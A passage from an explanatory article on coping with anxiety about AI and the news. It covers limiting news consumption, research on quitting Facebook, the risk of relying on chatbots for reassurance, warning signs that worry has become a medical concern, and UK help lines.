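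Jo also recommends choosing a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent on them and not checking before bed. Cutting back has some experimental support. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The users became slightly happier but knew less about the news. Madhavapeddy suggests a gentler method, a feed reader, which collects new posts from sites the user has chosen. Maya might read hers for 15 minutes twice a week, or 26 hours a year.

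Learning to use AI may also help, because practical understanding appears to protect people against the distress of feeling left behind (Petrova, 2026, *Fear of missing out on AI is linked to anxiety and depression*). But asking a chatbot for reassurance every night is a bad way to get that understanding. A contributor with obsessive-compulsive disorder told the charity Mind that turning to AI for reassurance could become a compulsion, and Jo warns that chatbots can replace the friends and carers an anxious person needs.

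People who are afraid are often advised to take action, but the evidence that this helps is indirect. Matthew Billet, a psychologist who studies beliefs about the end of the world, told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress other people if they believe their actions matter and expect a utopia afterwards. Maya may believe that her letter matters without expecting a utopia, so the finding may not apply to her.

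Ordinary worry becomes a medical concern when it lasts and starts to damage someone's life. Jo's signs include poor sleep, falling performance at work or school, and withdrawal from other people. Adults in England can refer themselves for NHS talking therapy without seeing a doctor first. Anyone in Britain who is thinking about suicide can ring Samaritans on 116 123 at any hour, or 999 if they are in immediate danger.
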